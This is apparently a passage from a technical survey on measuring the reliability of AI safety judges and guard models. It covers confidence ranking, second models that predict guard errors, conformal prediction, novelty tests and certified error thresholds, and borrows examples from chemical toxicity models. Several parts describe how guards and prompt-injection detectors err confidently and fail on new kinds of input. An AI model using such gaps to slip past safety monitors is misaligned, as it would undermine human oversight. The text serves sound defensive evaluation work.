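A judge with 91% overall accuracy could answer 91% of inputs without an error if its confidence scores ranked every correct verdict above every wrong one. On image classifiers, temperature scaling barely changed how far the ranking fell short of this limit. Averaging five separately trained networks helped most, because it changed how the inputs were ranked. The shortfall grew when the researchers corrupted the images or used medical scans from a different hospital, so confidence was less useful on unfamiliar inputs.

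Confident errors also occur in systems much closer to safety judges. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three detectors of prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads) and found that they classified the attacks they missed as harmless with near-total confidence. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) counted the wrong verdicts that guard models gave with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard had a high rate of these errors, although it was among the most accurate guards tested. An operator who reviewed only low-confidence verdicts would miss all of these confident errors.

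### Predicting whether a guard is right

Instead of relying on the guard's own confidence, an operator can train a second model to predict its errors. Faulkner and colleagues did this in CorrectGuard. The second model receives an input x and the guard's verdict ŷ, and estimates the probability that the verdict matches the true label y:

c(x, ŷ) = P(y = ŷ | x, ŷ)

The intended user is an operator whose privacy rules prevent people from reading live traffic. The second model learns from labelled public data and is then used on conversations that nobody can label.

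To imitate a change of source, the researchers held out each of 13 datasets in turn, trained the second model on the other 12 and tested it on the held-out one. The datasets contained harmful requests, jailbreaks, hidden instructions, attempts to extract secrets, and harmless prompts. The researchers did this for three guards: Granite Guardian 3.1, Qwen3Guard and GPT-OSS-Safeguard.

Some of the second models were versions of GPT-5.4 prompted with ten labelled examples, and others were smaller language models fine-tuned for the task. The cheapest were small neural networks that used a text embedding and the guard's verdict. One version reduced each number in the embedding to a single bit and added noise to make the original text harder to reconstruct.

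The table shows each guard's average accuracy, followed by how many percentage points more accurate the second model was than a rule that always trusts the guard.

| Second model | Granite Guardian 3.1 | Qwen3Guard | GPT-OSS-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (guard's accuracy) | 58% | 68% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4, best prompting method | +25.8 | +11.2 | +13.6 |
| Fine-tuned Phi-4 | +14.8 | +8.2 | +6.8 |
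| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 | +6.0 | −2.3 | −0.9 |
| Network using embeddings | +14.4 | +3.0 | +1.2 |
| Network using one-bit embeddings | +0.9 | −0.5 | +3.1 |

The gains were largest for the weakest guard. On GPT-OSS-Safeguard, the strongest guard, the embedding network gained only 1.2 points and caught 29% of the wrong verdicts. Results also differed between datasets in ways the averages don't show. The best GPT-5.4 method for Qwen3Guard improved accuracy on only six of the 13 datasets.

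The gains from GPT-5.4 are hard to interpret. With only two labels, predicting that a guard's verdict is wrong is the same as giving the opposite verdict. GPT-5.4 may therefore have done well because it is a better judge than the guards, without having learned anything about their particular weaknesses. Comparing its predictions with its own direct verdicts would settle this, but the main comparison is with always trusting the guard.

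The second models' probabilities were poorly calibrated on new sources. The smallest average gap between predicted and observed error rates was 20.6 percentage points, for Phi-4 predicting the errors of GPT-OSS-Safeguard. GPT-5.4 isn't included because it returned no probabilities. The same pairing still ranked verdicts fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.781. The embedding network's AUROC was about 0.7 for all three guards, so a model trained on labelled errors can get some information about errors from an embedding, even on an unseen dataset.

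Faulkner and colleagues then accepted verdicts starting with those predicted most likely to be correct. Across all verdicts, 33% to 44% were wrong, depending on the guard. With the best ranking for each guard, they could keep 23.8% to 36.1% of verdicts at an observed error rate of 10%, and 37.5% to 52.0% at 15%. With the one-bit embeddings, they could keep 14.4% of GPT-OSS-Safeguard's verdicts at a 10% error rate and less than 2% of the other guards'.

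These error rates come from the test labels, which an operator wouldn't have for live traffic. Because the probabilities are poorly calibrated, a threshold chosen on old data could let through far more errors on a new source, and guaranteeing an error limit requires a separate method. The study uses only each guard's verdict, so it doesn't show whether a second model ranks errors better than the guard's own confidence does.

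### When to use each signal

For inputs like those in the reference set, low confidence is the better sign to check first. Confidence ranked errors better than distance did for chemicals and familiar images, and it helped identify which verdicts to review in Hu's tests of safety judges. Unfamiliarity is more useful as a warning that nobody has tested the judge on this kind of input, so its confidence may not predict errors as well as it usually does.

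Whether to act on that warning depends on how accurate the judge is on unfamiliar inputs. In the earlier example of 1,000 verdicts, the judge made 45 errors on 900 familiar inputs and 45 on 100 unfamiliar ones. Suppose the operator has time for 200 reviews and the judge is highly confident about every unfamiliar input. Suppose also that the 100 least confident familiar verdicts contain 30 errors and the 200 least confident contain 38. Reviewing the 200 least confident verdicts would leave 52 errors among the 800 accepted ones, or 6.5%. Reviewing all the unfamiliar inputs and the 100 least confident familiar ones would leave 15 errors, or 1.9%.

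Suppose the judge is as accurate on unfamiliar inputs as on familiar ones, so that only 5 of those 100 verdicts are wrong. Reviewing by confidence alone would then leave 12 errors, compared with 15 if half the reviews went to unfamiliar inputs. The operator can find out which case applies by labelling a sample of unfamiliar inputs, including some with high-confidence verdicts.

The example first filters out verdicts on inputs that are too novel, then ranks the rest by confidence, much like the order of Hanser's three questions for chemists. Unlike adding the two scores together, filtering first prevents small differences in distance from reordering the confident, familiar verdicts, as they may have done in ShiftGuard. The novelty limit should be loose enough to let most ordinary inputs through, since Skin Doctor's strict limit rejected many compounds that the model could have handled.

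An operator with enough labelled errors from several sources can instead train a second model on the embedding, the verdict and the guard's confidence. The test should hold out whole sources, as CorrectGuard did, and compare the second model with confidence alone. If a guard returns no confidence score, a second model or a check against the labels of similar conversations may be the only way to rank its verdicts by how likely they are to be wrong.

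## What does conformal prediction guarantee about a verdict?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that gives a set of labels instead of a single verdict, and guarantees that the set contains the true label at least as often as the operator chose in advance. Confidence and novelty scores can rank a judge's verdicts, but an operator can't tell from the ranking how many of the most trusted ones will be wrong. Conformal prediction works with any judge, but the guarantee holds only if new inputs resemble the labelled examples the operator used to set up the method.

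### From probabilities to a set of labels

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, needs a calibration set of labelled examples that played no part in training the judge. Jeliazkova, Kochev and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Heuristics*, set out the procedure for chemical models. For a safety judge, it has three steps:

1. Run the judge on each of the n calibration examples and record a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the probability the judge gave to the true label.
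2. Choose an error level α, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and take the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call this score q.
3. For a new input, put every label y in the set for which 1 − p(y) ≤ q.

With 99 calibration examples and an error level of 10%, the position is 100 × 0.9, so q is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.80, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.20. When the judge calls an input harmful with 95% confidence, "harmless" has a probability of 0.05, so the set contains only "harmful". At 70% confidence, "harmless" has a probability of 0.30, so the set contains both labels. The operator can accept the label when the set contains only one and send the other inputs for review.

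An accurate judge has lower nonconformity scores, so q is lower too. If q were 0.30, a label would need a probability of at least 0.70, and a verdict with 60% confidence would produce an empty set. Because a two-label judge's probabilities always sum to one, an empty set means only that neither label is clearly more probable. It isn't a sign that the input is unlike anything in the calibration set, which is how Jeliazkova and colleagues interpret an empty set for a molecule.

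Many researchers describe the same test using a conformal p-value for each label:

p-value(y) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the score of y) / (n + 1)

A label enters the set if its p-value is above α. In the example, a label with a probability of 0.05 has a nonconformity score of 0.95. If three of the 99 calibration scores are at least that high, its p-value is 4/100, so the label is left out of the set.

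### Why the guarantee holds

The guarantee relies on exchangeability, the assumption that shuffling the new example in with the calibration examples wouldn't change their joint distribution. The new input's score for its true label and the 99 calibration scores make 100 scores in total. If the 100 examples are exchangeable and no scores tie, the new score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. In that case, it is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score, and the true label enters the set. The operator doesn't need to know which label is true, because both labels get the same test.

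The guarantee doesn't depend on how good the judge is. A judge whose scores are unrelated to the true labels can still meet it by returning both labels most of the time. Readers therefore need to consider both coverage, which is the share of cases whose true label is in the set, and the share of inputs that get a single label.

Coverage also has an upper limit. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, give it as 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), which is 91% in the example. At a 10% error level, the calibration set needs at least nine examples. With eight, the threshold would have to be the ninth smallest of eight scores, so the prediction set always includes both labels.

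Nine examples are enough for the 90% guarantee but too few for a reliable threshold, because the 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. An unlucky set gives a threshold that is too low, and the operator uses that threshold for every input. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) gives the distribution of true coverage for one fixed set. With 99 examples and a 10% error level, the distribution is Beta(90, 10), which has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so an operator could easily get true coverage of 87%. With 999 examples, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point.

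### Separate thresholds for harmful and harmless inputs

Harmful inputs are often rare, and an overall coverage guarantee can hide poor coverage of a rare class. If 10% of inputs are harmful, prediction sets could contain the true label for 98% of harmless inputs but only 18% of harmful ones and still have 90% coverage overall.

Class-wise calibration, also called Mondrian conformal prediction, prevents this. The operator sets a separate threshold for testing each label, "harmful" or "harmless", using only the scores of calibration examples from that class. Coverage is then at least 90% on average within each class.

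Suppose the judge often misses harmful inputs, so the threshold is 0.95 for "harmful" and 0.40 for "harmless". "Harmful" then enters the set if its probability is at least 0.05, and "harmless" if its probability is at least 0.60. "Harmless" is therefore the only label in the set when its probability is above 0.95. An input with a 0.45 probability of being harmful gets only the label "harmful", although the judge's own verdict would be "harmless".

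The class-wise guarantee also holds when the share of harmful inputs changes, as long as the inputs within each class stay the same. An operator can calibrate on a set that is half harmful and use the thresholds on traffic that is 1% harmful. But most of the single "harmful" labels may then be wrong. Among 10,000 inputs, the guarantee allows 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones to get only the label "harmful". If 90 of the 100 harmful inputs also get only that label, 92% of the single "harmful" labels would be false alarms.

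Each class needs enough calibration examples of its own. In *Studying and mitigating the effects of data drifts on ML model performance*, Morger, Garcia de Lomana and colleagues (2022) point out that a calibration set with four toxic compounds can produce only five different p-values for the toxic class. The lowest is 1/5, so at a 10% error level the model could never rule out toxicity.

### What a single label doesn't guarantee

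The guarantee covers all the sets together, but an operator who accepts only single labels needs to know how many of those are wrong. A set with both labels can't be wrong, so the errors are concentrated in the single labels. Suppose 60 of 100 inputs get a single label and 40 get both. If all 10 permitted errors occur, they fall among the 60, and 16.7% of the single labels are wrong. If only 20 inputs got a single label, the same 10 errors would make half of them wrong. To limit the error rate among accepted labels directly, the operator has to choose the threshold in a different way.

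The threshold is applied only to the judge's probabilities, so a set with a single label is also no evidence that the judge understands the input. If a judge is 99% confident that a strange role-play is harmless, the set contains only "harmless", even if the role-play is harmful.

Such errors don't violate the guarantee if they are rare enough. In the earlier example, 100 of every 1,000 inputs are unfamiliar. Coverage could be 94.4% on the familiar inputs and 50% on the unfamiliar ones, and still be 90% overall. Jeliazkova and colleagues warn of the same problem in chemistry, where sets could contain the truth too often for drug-like compounds and too rarely for environmental contaminants.

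An operator can bring novelty into the nonconformity score by dividing it by σ(x), the size of error expected for an input like x:

s(x, y) = (1 − p(y)) / σ(x)

Jeliazkova and colleagues use this idea for numerical predictions, and suggest that existing applicability-domain measures could supply σ. Suppose σ is 1 for ordinary inputs and 1.5 for the strange role-play, and that q is still 0.80 after recalibration. The label "harmful" has a probability of 0.01, so its score is 0.99/1.5, or 0.66. That is below q, so the label now enters the set. The operator would see both labels and send the conversation for review. This only helps if the role-play gets a high novelty score, and it still doesn't guarantee 90% coverage on role-plays.

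Conformal methods are still new to this field. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection based on Conformalized Estimates* (2024) builds conformal sets for a toxicity classifier and also accounts for disagreement between annotators. But *C-SafeGen* (2026) notes that researchers had not yet adapted the approach to certifying the safety of language models.

### A guaranteed limit for novelty checks

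Conformal p-values can also test whether an input is familiar. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, apply them to any score that measures how unusual an example is. Written for a novelty score, where higher means stranger, the formula is:

p-value = (1 + number of calibration examples at least as novel as the new input) / (n + 1)

If three of 99 familiar examples are at least as novel as a new input, the new input's p-value is 0.04. An operator who flags every input with a p-value of 0.05 or less will flag at most 5% of familiar inputs on average. The examples must be familiar, but they don't need harm labels, so they are much easier to collect than a calibration set for verdicts.

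The rule is similar to the 95th-percentile distance cutoff that chemists use, except that the calibration examples must be separate from the reference examples used to define the score.

The limit applies only to familiar inputs, and it doesn't show how many strange ones the check will catch. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are strange, a 5% limit allows about 495 familiar inputs to be flagged. Even a check that caught every strange input would then be wrong about 83% of the inputs it flagged. Bates and colleagues show that an operator can limit this share instead, using the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure:

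1. Sort the p-values of all m new inputs from lowest to highest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m.
3. Flag the inputs with the k lowest p-values.

This procedure needs a large calibration set. With 99 calibration examples, no p-value can be below 0.01. With 1,000 new inputs and a limit of 10%, the procedure then can't flag anything unless at least 100 of those inputs have a p-value of 0.01. With 9,999 calibration examples, it could flag as few as one input.

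An operator might also combine a day's p-values to test whether traffic has changed. Fisher's method, a standard way to do this, assumes that the p-values are independent, but they all depend on the same calibration set. Bates and colleagues calculate that with three times as many new inputs as calibration examples, the test's false alarm rate would be 20.5% instead of the intended 5%. They give a corrected threshold for the test. They also give adjusted p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%, and not only on average, though using them can mean catching fewer unusual inputs.

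The tutorial *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) uses the same test to find toxic comments, with a toxicity model's output in place of the novelty score. Calibrating on harmless comments limits the share of harmless comments that the system flags, but not the share of toxic comments it misses. In the tutorial's examples, the system missed a French insult and flagged an Italian complaint about an encyclopedia.

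*Polysemantic Dropout* (Gupta, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) tested conformal novelty detection on two specialised language models, one trained for eye medicine and the other for mental health. The method switches off a layer's most active neurons a few at a time, up to 30, and uses GPT-4o to check after each step whether the model's answer to a question still means the same. The fewer neurons it takes to change the answer, the higher the question's novelty score.

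The program does this in three layers and calculates a p-value for each. It then doubles their average, which keeps the limit valid even though the p-values are related. For example, p-values of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 combine to 0.08.

The table shows the AUROC for telling each model's own kind of question from questions about COVID-19 and from medical exam questions.

| Score | Eye model, COVID-19 | Eye model, exams | Mental-health model, COVID-19 | Mental-health model, exams |
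|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, layer 7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| P-value, layer 7 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Combined p-value, three layers | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The large gap between the first two rows is puzzling. Conformal p-values rank inputs in the same order as the raw scores, apart from ties, so converting the scores to p-values shouldn't improve AUROC. The two calculations probably differed in some other way, perhaps in how they treated answers that never changed.

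The share of familiar questions flagged stayed within the limit for the eye model at every threshold tested. For the mental-health model, it exceeded the limit at some of the higher thresholds. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to unrepresentative calibration data, but the way they combine layers may also contribute. They leave a layer out of the average when the answer doesn't change after 30 neurons. The question looks most familiar in those layers, so leaving them out lowers the combined p-value and makes the program more likely to flag the question.

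Neither model was a safety judge, and the test didn't measure whether unfamiliar questions got wrong answers. The method also has to run the model many times for each question, which would be slow for a guard model on live traffic.

### Conformal prediction for toxicity models

Norinder and colleagues proposed conformal prediction in 2014 as an alternative to the applicability domain. Cortés-Ciriano and Bender (2019), in *Concepts and Applications of Conformal Prediction in Computational Drug Discovery*, credit that study with introducing the method to QSAR modelling. They report that it used random forests and class-wise calibration on ten public datasets. They explain the method's appeal by comparing it with distance checks: errors may tend to grow with distance, but a chemist can't work out from that tendency what share of predictions will be wrong.

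Jeliazkova and colleagues tested the method on more than 100 models on the VEGA platform, with a target coverage of 90%. Most of VEGA's classifiers return a label without probabilities, so the researchers trained a second model to predict, from a molecule's structure, how many categories the label was likely to be off by, and converted that prediction into probabilities. An operator could do the same for a judge that returns only text. If a second model estimates a 10% chance that the verdict is wrong, the verdict gets a probability of 0.9 and the other label gets 0.1.

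Coverage was close to or above 90% for nearly all the models. For numerical predictions, coverage ranged from 88.8% at low values of VEGA's domain index to 99.2% at high values. These figures pool training and test substances, so coverage on new substances could be lower. For the classifiers, the share of predictions with a single label rose from 42% at the lowest index values to 73% at the highest.

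The researchers then ran the models on about 500,000 chemicals from a US government inventory. The average share of single labels rose steadily from 33% to 65% across four bands of the index. They report this as a perfect rank correlation, but it compares only four averages. For individual predictions on VEGA's own data, the median correlation across 45 classifiers was 0.216. Coverage on the inventory is unknown because the researchers treated the true values as unavailable.

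A substance with a high index can also have a wide conformal interval. Trifluralin, the herbicide with a perfect index, had a 90% interval for its harmless dose that ran from about 8 to 2,000 mg per kg of body weight. The interval contained the measured value of 154 but was too wide to be of much use. Diethylnitrosamine had a low index and a much narrower interval, spanning a factor of about eight, and the measured value was just outside it.

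Prediction sets are more informative when there are more than two categories. For 2,3,4-trichloroaniline, one VEGA model predicted the most toxic of four categories, but the true category was the second most toxic. The prediction set contained both, so a regulator could still conclude that the substance was highly toxic to fish. For a judge with two labels, a set containing both gives no information about harm. For a guard with three labels, such as Qwen3Guard, the set could contain "controversial" and "unsafe", which at least rules out "safe".

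Chemists can use the two approaches together. *ProQSAR*, a modelling toolkit, reports both domain checks and conformal sets, so a user can reject unfamiliar molecules and see how uncertain the model is about the rest.

### What happens when the inputs change

Cortés-Ciriano and Bender describe a 2018 experiment in which the guarantee failed because the calibration molecules were inactive and the new ones were active. Morger and colleagues studied a more common cause of failure, the passage of time. They trained classifiers on older data for 12 proteins linked to toxicity and tested them on compounds published at least five to ten years later. They used class-wise calibration with an error level of 20%, so coverage should have been about 80%.

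They also tried replacing the calibration set with more recent examples without changing the classifier, a remedy from *Assessing the calibration in toxicological in vitro models with conformal prediction* (Morger, Svensson and colleagues, 2021). The table shows averages over the 12 proteins, with toxic and non-toxic compounds weighted equally.

| Calibration data | Test data | Coverage | Inputs with a single label | Single labels that were correct |
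|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 81% | 93% | 87% |
| Old | Newest | 56% | 83% | 65% |
| More recent | Newest | 73% | 79% | 65% |
| Most recent before the test data | Newest | 76% | 74% | 66% |
| Both recent sets | Newest | 77% | 73% | 67% |

Newer calibration data recovered most of the lost coverage because more compounds got both labels. The single labels were no more accurate. About a third were still wrong, so an operator who accepted them would have gained little from the better coverage. Combining the two recent sets increased the number of calibration examples from about 500 to 1,000 but made almost no difference.

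Two classifiers trained on public data did even worse on compounds from the chemical company BASF. One predicted liver damage, and the other predicted a kind of genetic damage that shows up as small fragments called micronuclei. Each table cell gives, in order, coverage, the share of inputs with a single label, and the share of those labels that were correct.

| Test | Liver damage | Micronuclei |
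|---|---|---|
| Public data | 81% / 81% / 77% | 82% / 79% / 77% |
| Company data, old calibration set | 47% / 89% / 43% | 50% / 94% / 49% |
| Company data, new calibration set | 82% / 38% / 49% | 74% / 40% / 39% |

With the old calibration set, every company compound that caused micronuclei got a single label, and it was always wrong. Class-wise calibration was supposed to limit errors in that class, but it couldn't once the compounds differed from those in the calibration set. A safety judge could fail in the same way if a new kind of attack made it confident that every harmful request was harmless.

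Inconsistent labels may have caused part of the liver problem. The public and company data came from different laboratory tests and species, so the same compound could be labeled differently in each. A similar problem arises when a judge is moved to an operator with a different harm policy. Recalibrating on examples labeled under the new policy can restore coverage, but the judge's verdicts still follow the old policy.

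### Weighting the calibration examples

An operator without new labels can sometimes correct for a change by giving more weight to the calibration examples that most resemble new inputs. *ConfHit* (2026) traces this version, weighted conformal prediction, to work by Tibshirani and colleagues in 2019. The weight of an example x is the ratio of two densities:

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_calibration(x)

The threshold is the lowest score q for which the examples scoring q or less carry at least 1 − α of the total weight. The total includes the new input's weight. If all the weights are equal, the threshold is the same as before.

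Suppose 90 of the 99 calibration examples are in English and nine are in Hindi, but half of new traffic is in Hindi. Each Hindi example should then count ten times as much as an English one. The calibration examples have a total weight of 180, and a new Hindi input adds 10. At a 10% error level, the examples at or below the threshold need a total weight of at least 171. Leaving out even one Hindi example would reduce that weight to 170 or less, so the threshold can't be lower than the highest Hindi score. If the judge was confidently wrong on one of the nine Hindi examples, almost every new Hindi input will get both labels.

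An operator can easily count the texts in each language, but the method needs the ratio for every difference that matters. The operator can estimate this ratio by training a classifier to tell calibration texts from recent traffic, which requires no harm labels. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of each and gives a text a 75% chance of being recent, the text's estimated weight is 0.75/0.25, or 3. The guarantee then depends on how accurate this estimate is.

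Weighting also can't make up for missing calibration data. If the calibration set contains no Telugu, the ratio for a Telugu conversation is infinite, and reweighting English examples won't help. The method assumes that only the mix of inputs has changed, so the same text would still get the same label. A new harm policy breaks this assumption, as the different laboratory tests did for liver damage.

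### Intervals for judges that give scores

When a judge rates responses on a scale, conformal prediction can turn each rating into an interval. On the jailbreak audit's scale, where 3 or more out of 5 counts as harmful, an interval from 3.4 to 4.8 would support a harmful verdict, one from 1.2 to 2.6 would support a harmless verdict, and one from 2.2 to 3.9 would support neither. Jeliazkova and colleagues read intervals the same way against regulatory limits on how much a chemical may build up in living things.

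Researchers have so far tested such intervals mostly on ratings of writing and reasoning quality. Sheng and colleagues compared nine ways of building them, using ratings by three language models and a target coverage of 90%. Most methods came close to the target on summaries, but many fell well short on four sets of reasoning problems with about 200 examples each. One method covered only 69% of the human ratings when GPT-4o mini judged answers to reading questions.

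Sheng and colleagues suggest that the reasoning sets were too small for good calibration. But a small calibration set shouldn't lower average coverage, and their results are averaged over 30 random splits. Some of the methods may violate the guarantee's conditions, for example by using the same examples to fit a model and to set its threshold. An operator should therefore measure coverage on labelled examples even when a method comes with a proof.

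The intervals were often wide. For summary coherence, one of the best methods gave intervals with an average width of 2.62 on a 1-to-5 scale. Extending the ends of each interval to the nearest possible rating improved coverage, because many human ratings had fallen just outside the original intervals.

In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) used a simpler method on 240 summaries with four judges. They measured how far each judge's rating was from the human one, found the threshold q, and included every rating within q of the judge's in the prediction set. Coverage met the 90% target for every judge and every quality rated. But for fluency and factual consistency, the sets contained almost all of the five possible ratings, so they ruled out very little.

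They propose using the size of the set to decide which ratings to trust, but with this method the size depends only on the rating. If q is 2, a rating of 3 always gives a set of all five possible ratings, while a rating of 1 or 5 always gives a set of three. A confusing summary and a clear one get sets of the same size if the judge rates both 3. Across all the data, larger sets went with larger errors (a correlation of 0.576), but much of this reflects differences between the qualities rated. Within each quality, the correlation ranged from −0.01 to 0.34.

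*Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) combines the intervals of three judges, giving more weight to the more reliable ones, and recalibrates the result on another set of labelled examples. Liu proves that the final interval should contain the human rating at least 90% of the time, but in the published results it often doesn't. With one method, on a set of reading questions, the three judges' intervals contained the human rating 73.1%, 76.5% and 72.7% of the time, and the combined interval contained it 74.0% of the time. That is about the average of the three, so combining the judges brought no clear benefit. It is also well below 90%, so the recalibration can't have worked as the proof requires.

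## How can one certify the inputs a judge may decide alone?

With a certified threshold, the operator chooses a limit on the accepted error rate in advance and gets a stated confidence, such as 95%, that the true rate is below it. Conformal sets don't limit this rate, and CorrectGuard could only measure it afterwards, from the test labels.

### Testing thresholds in order

The operator needs labelled examples that played no part in training the judge, and uses them as follows:

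1. Split the examples at random into two halves.
2. Use the first half to propose a few thresholds for the confidence score.
3. On the second half, start with the strictest threshold. Count the examples it accepts (n) and the wrong verdicts among them (k), then calculate an upper bound on the error rate.
4. If the bound is within the limit, test the next, looser threshold. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed. If none passed, the judge decides nothing alone.

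Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, explain why the bound works. Once the threshold is fixed, every accepted example has the same chance r of being wrong, so the number of errors follows a binomial distribution. The upper bound, named after Clopper and Pearson, is the value of r at which k or fewer errors would have only a small probability δ:

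Σ C(n, i) rⁱ (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, summed from i = 0 to k

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. If there are no errors, the formula reduces to (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05.

The second half has to be separate because a threshold tends to look better on the data used to choose it. Running several tests also gives several chances to pass a bad threshold by luck. Testing in order solves this because the operator can only end up with an unsafe threshold by passing the first unsafe one in the sequence, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

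Testing in this order can also end too early. If the strictest threshold accepts only 40 examples, it can't meet a 5% limit even with no errors, so testing stops there. The operator should therefore start with a threshold that accepted plenty of examples in the first half. The method also lets the judge answer more inputs if errors become steadily more common as confidence falls. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, found that this pattern weakens when a judge chooses among many answers. With five candidates, 10% to 24% of pairs of thresholds were in the wrong order, and with twenty, 27% to 46%.

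Dong and Shinnou use a method that doesn't depend on the order in which thresholds are tested. The operator fixes K thresholds before seeing any results, tests each at significance level δ/K, and uses the loosest that passes. The pseudocode in their paper instead tests every observed score as a threshold at the full δ, so anyone who copied it would lose the guarantee.

### How many labelled examples a certificate needs

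The table shows how many accepted examples the operator needs for 95% confidence, depending on how many of those verdicts are wrong.

| Wrong verdicts | 10% limit | 5% limit | 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| 5 | 103 | 208 | 1,049 |

The 59 examples include only inputs the judge answers, so certifying a judge that answers 60% of inputs takes about 99 labelled examples. Planning for this minimum is risky, because a judge with a true error rate of 2%, well within a 5% limit, has only a 30% chance of getting 59 verdicts right in a row.

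Certifying 20 kinds of input separately at a 5% error limit takes at least 59 accepted examples per kind, or 1,180 in total. Each kind then has up to a 5% chance of a false certificate. If all 20 error rates were just above the limit, the chance of at least one false certificate would be about 64%. Testing each kind at a significance level of 0.05/20 keeps that overall chance below 5%, but raises the minimum to 117 examples per kind, or 2,340 in total.

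Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculate how many accepted examples each group of inputs needs for an 80% chance of obtaining a certificate. For a judge with a true error rate of 5% and a limit of 10%, a single group needs 179 examples, and fifty groups need 450 each. If the true error rate is 9%, fifty groups need 13,407 each. Dividing inputs into more groups therefore adds far fewer examples per group than certifying a judge whose error rate is just below the limit.

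### Certified judges in three studies

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, certified judges that pick the better of two answers. A cheap judge goes first and passes cases to a stronger one when it isn't confident enough. The method guarantees a minimum rate of agreement with people on the cases the judges decide. On part of Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' votes between chatbots, GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement. The cascade guaranteed more than 80% and decided almost 80% of cases, even though it included models as small as Mistral-7B. But 80% agreement still allows one in five of those decisions to be wrong.

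*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) addresses the same task. It shows the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averages the probabilities, so a judge that simply favours the first answer looks uncertain. It then sets the threshold by awarding points. At a 10% limit, each correct accepted verdict earns 0.1 points and each wrong one loses 0.9, and the method uses the loosest threshold at which the total is at least 1. Ten correct verdicts are therefore enough if none are wrong, whereas the binomial test needs 29.

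SCOPE needs fewer examples partly because its guarantee is weaker. The error rate is supposed to stay within the limit on average over possible calibration sets, not with 95% confidence for the operator's own set. Even this weaker guarantee fails for some judges. Suppose a judge is wrong 20% of the time and its confidence is unrelated to its errors. In about 11% of calibration sets, its ten most confident verdicts are all correct, which is enough to set a threshold. Whatever the threshold, 20% of the new verdicts it accepts will be wrong. The proof fails because it treats the new example as if it had been used to set the threshold.

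The method worked in the experiments, where confidence was informative. With the error rate limited to 10%, four judges answered 25% to 54% of cases on MT-Bench, 43% to 58% on Chatbot Arena and 59% to 98% on RewardBench, an easier set. Their average error rates were between 9.7% and 9.9%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, which covers safety preferences, two judges answered only 14% and 20% of cases. Their error rates averaged about 9.5%, but the standard deviation between random splits of the data was 3 to 4 percentage points, so the error rate exceeded 10% in many of the splits.

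*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) is closer to safety judging because its judge labels one answer at a time as factually correct or incorrect. If the judge is uncertain, it can search the web and try again, with a second threshold for the new verdict. The table shows the share of answers that an 8-billion-parameter judge decided on each of four question sets. The corrected columns account for the number of threshold pairs the researchers tried.

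| Question set | 20% limit, no search | 20% limit, with search | 20% limit, corrected | 10% limit, with search | 10% limit, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 93% | 63% | 1% |
| Natural Questions | 7% | 82% | 5% | 2% | 0% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 0% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 30% | 4% | 0% |

Web search helped greatly, and average error rates stayed within the limits without correcting for multiple tests. But the 95% guarantee covers only a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, and the researchers chose theirs from up to a million pairs. Correcting for a million tests raises the number of error-free examples needed to meet a 10% limit from 29 to 160. This correction is stricter than necessary, since neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same answers. Using half of the data to propose a short sequence of pairs and the other half to test them in order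 would avoid most of the increase.

### Separate limits for misses and false alarms

When a judge compares two answers, wrongly preferring one is usually as bad as wrongly preferring the other, so one error limit is enough. For harm verdicts, a single limit can hide missed harmful inputs, just as overall coverage can. If 1% of inputs are harmful, a judge that labels everything harmless could pass a 5% limit.

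Even when few of the accepted "harmless" verdicts are wrong, the system may let through a large share of the harmful inputs. Suppose the judge receives 10,000 inputs, 100 of them harmful, and the operator accepts 9,000 "harmless" verdicts. If 40 of those 9,000 inputs are harmful, only about 0.4% of the accepted verdicts are wrong, but 40% of the harmful inputs got through. To estimate that share, the operator should test the system on a sample of harmful examples and count how many it would accept as harmless. The same binomial bound applies, with n as the number of harmful examples. A sample of harmless examples can be used in the same way to bound the false alarm rate.

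In the moderation test in *Available Guardrails*, Priye and colleagues certified only comments that a classifier had labelled toxic, so the result covers false alarms but not misses. At a 10% error limit, the system could act on 97% of those comments. This result depends on how common toxic comments are. In the dataset the researchers built, 48% of all comments and 89% of flagged comments were toxic. If only 5% of comments were toxic and the classifier behaved the same way on each class, about 31% of flagged comments would be toxic, and the certificate would no longer hold.

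### When new inputs differ from the tested ones

A certificate applies only to inputs like those in the test. When Badshah and colleagues set SCOPE's threshold on RewardBench and used it on harder sets, the error rate reached 20%, twice the 10% limit.

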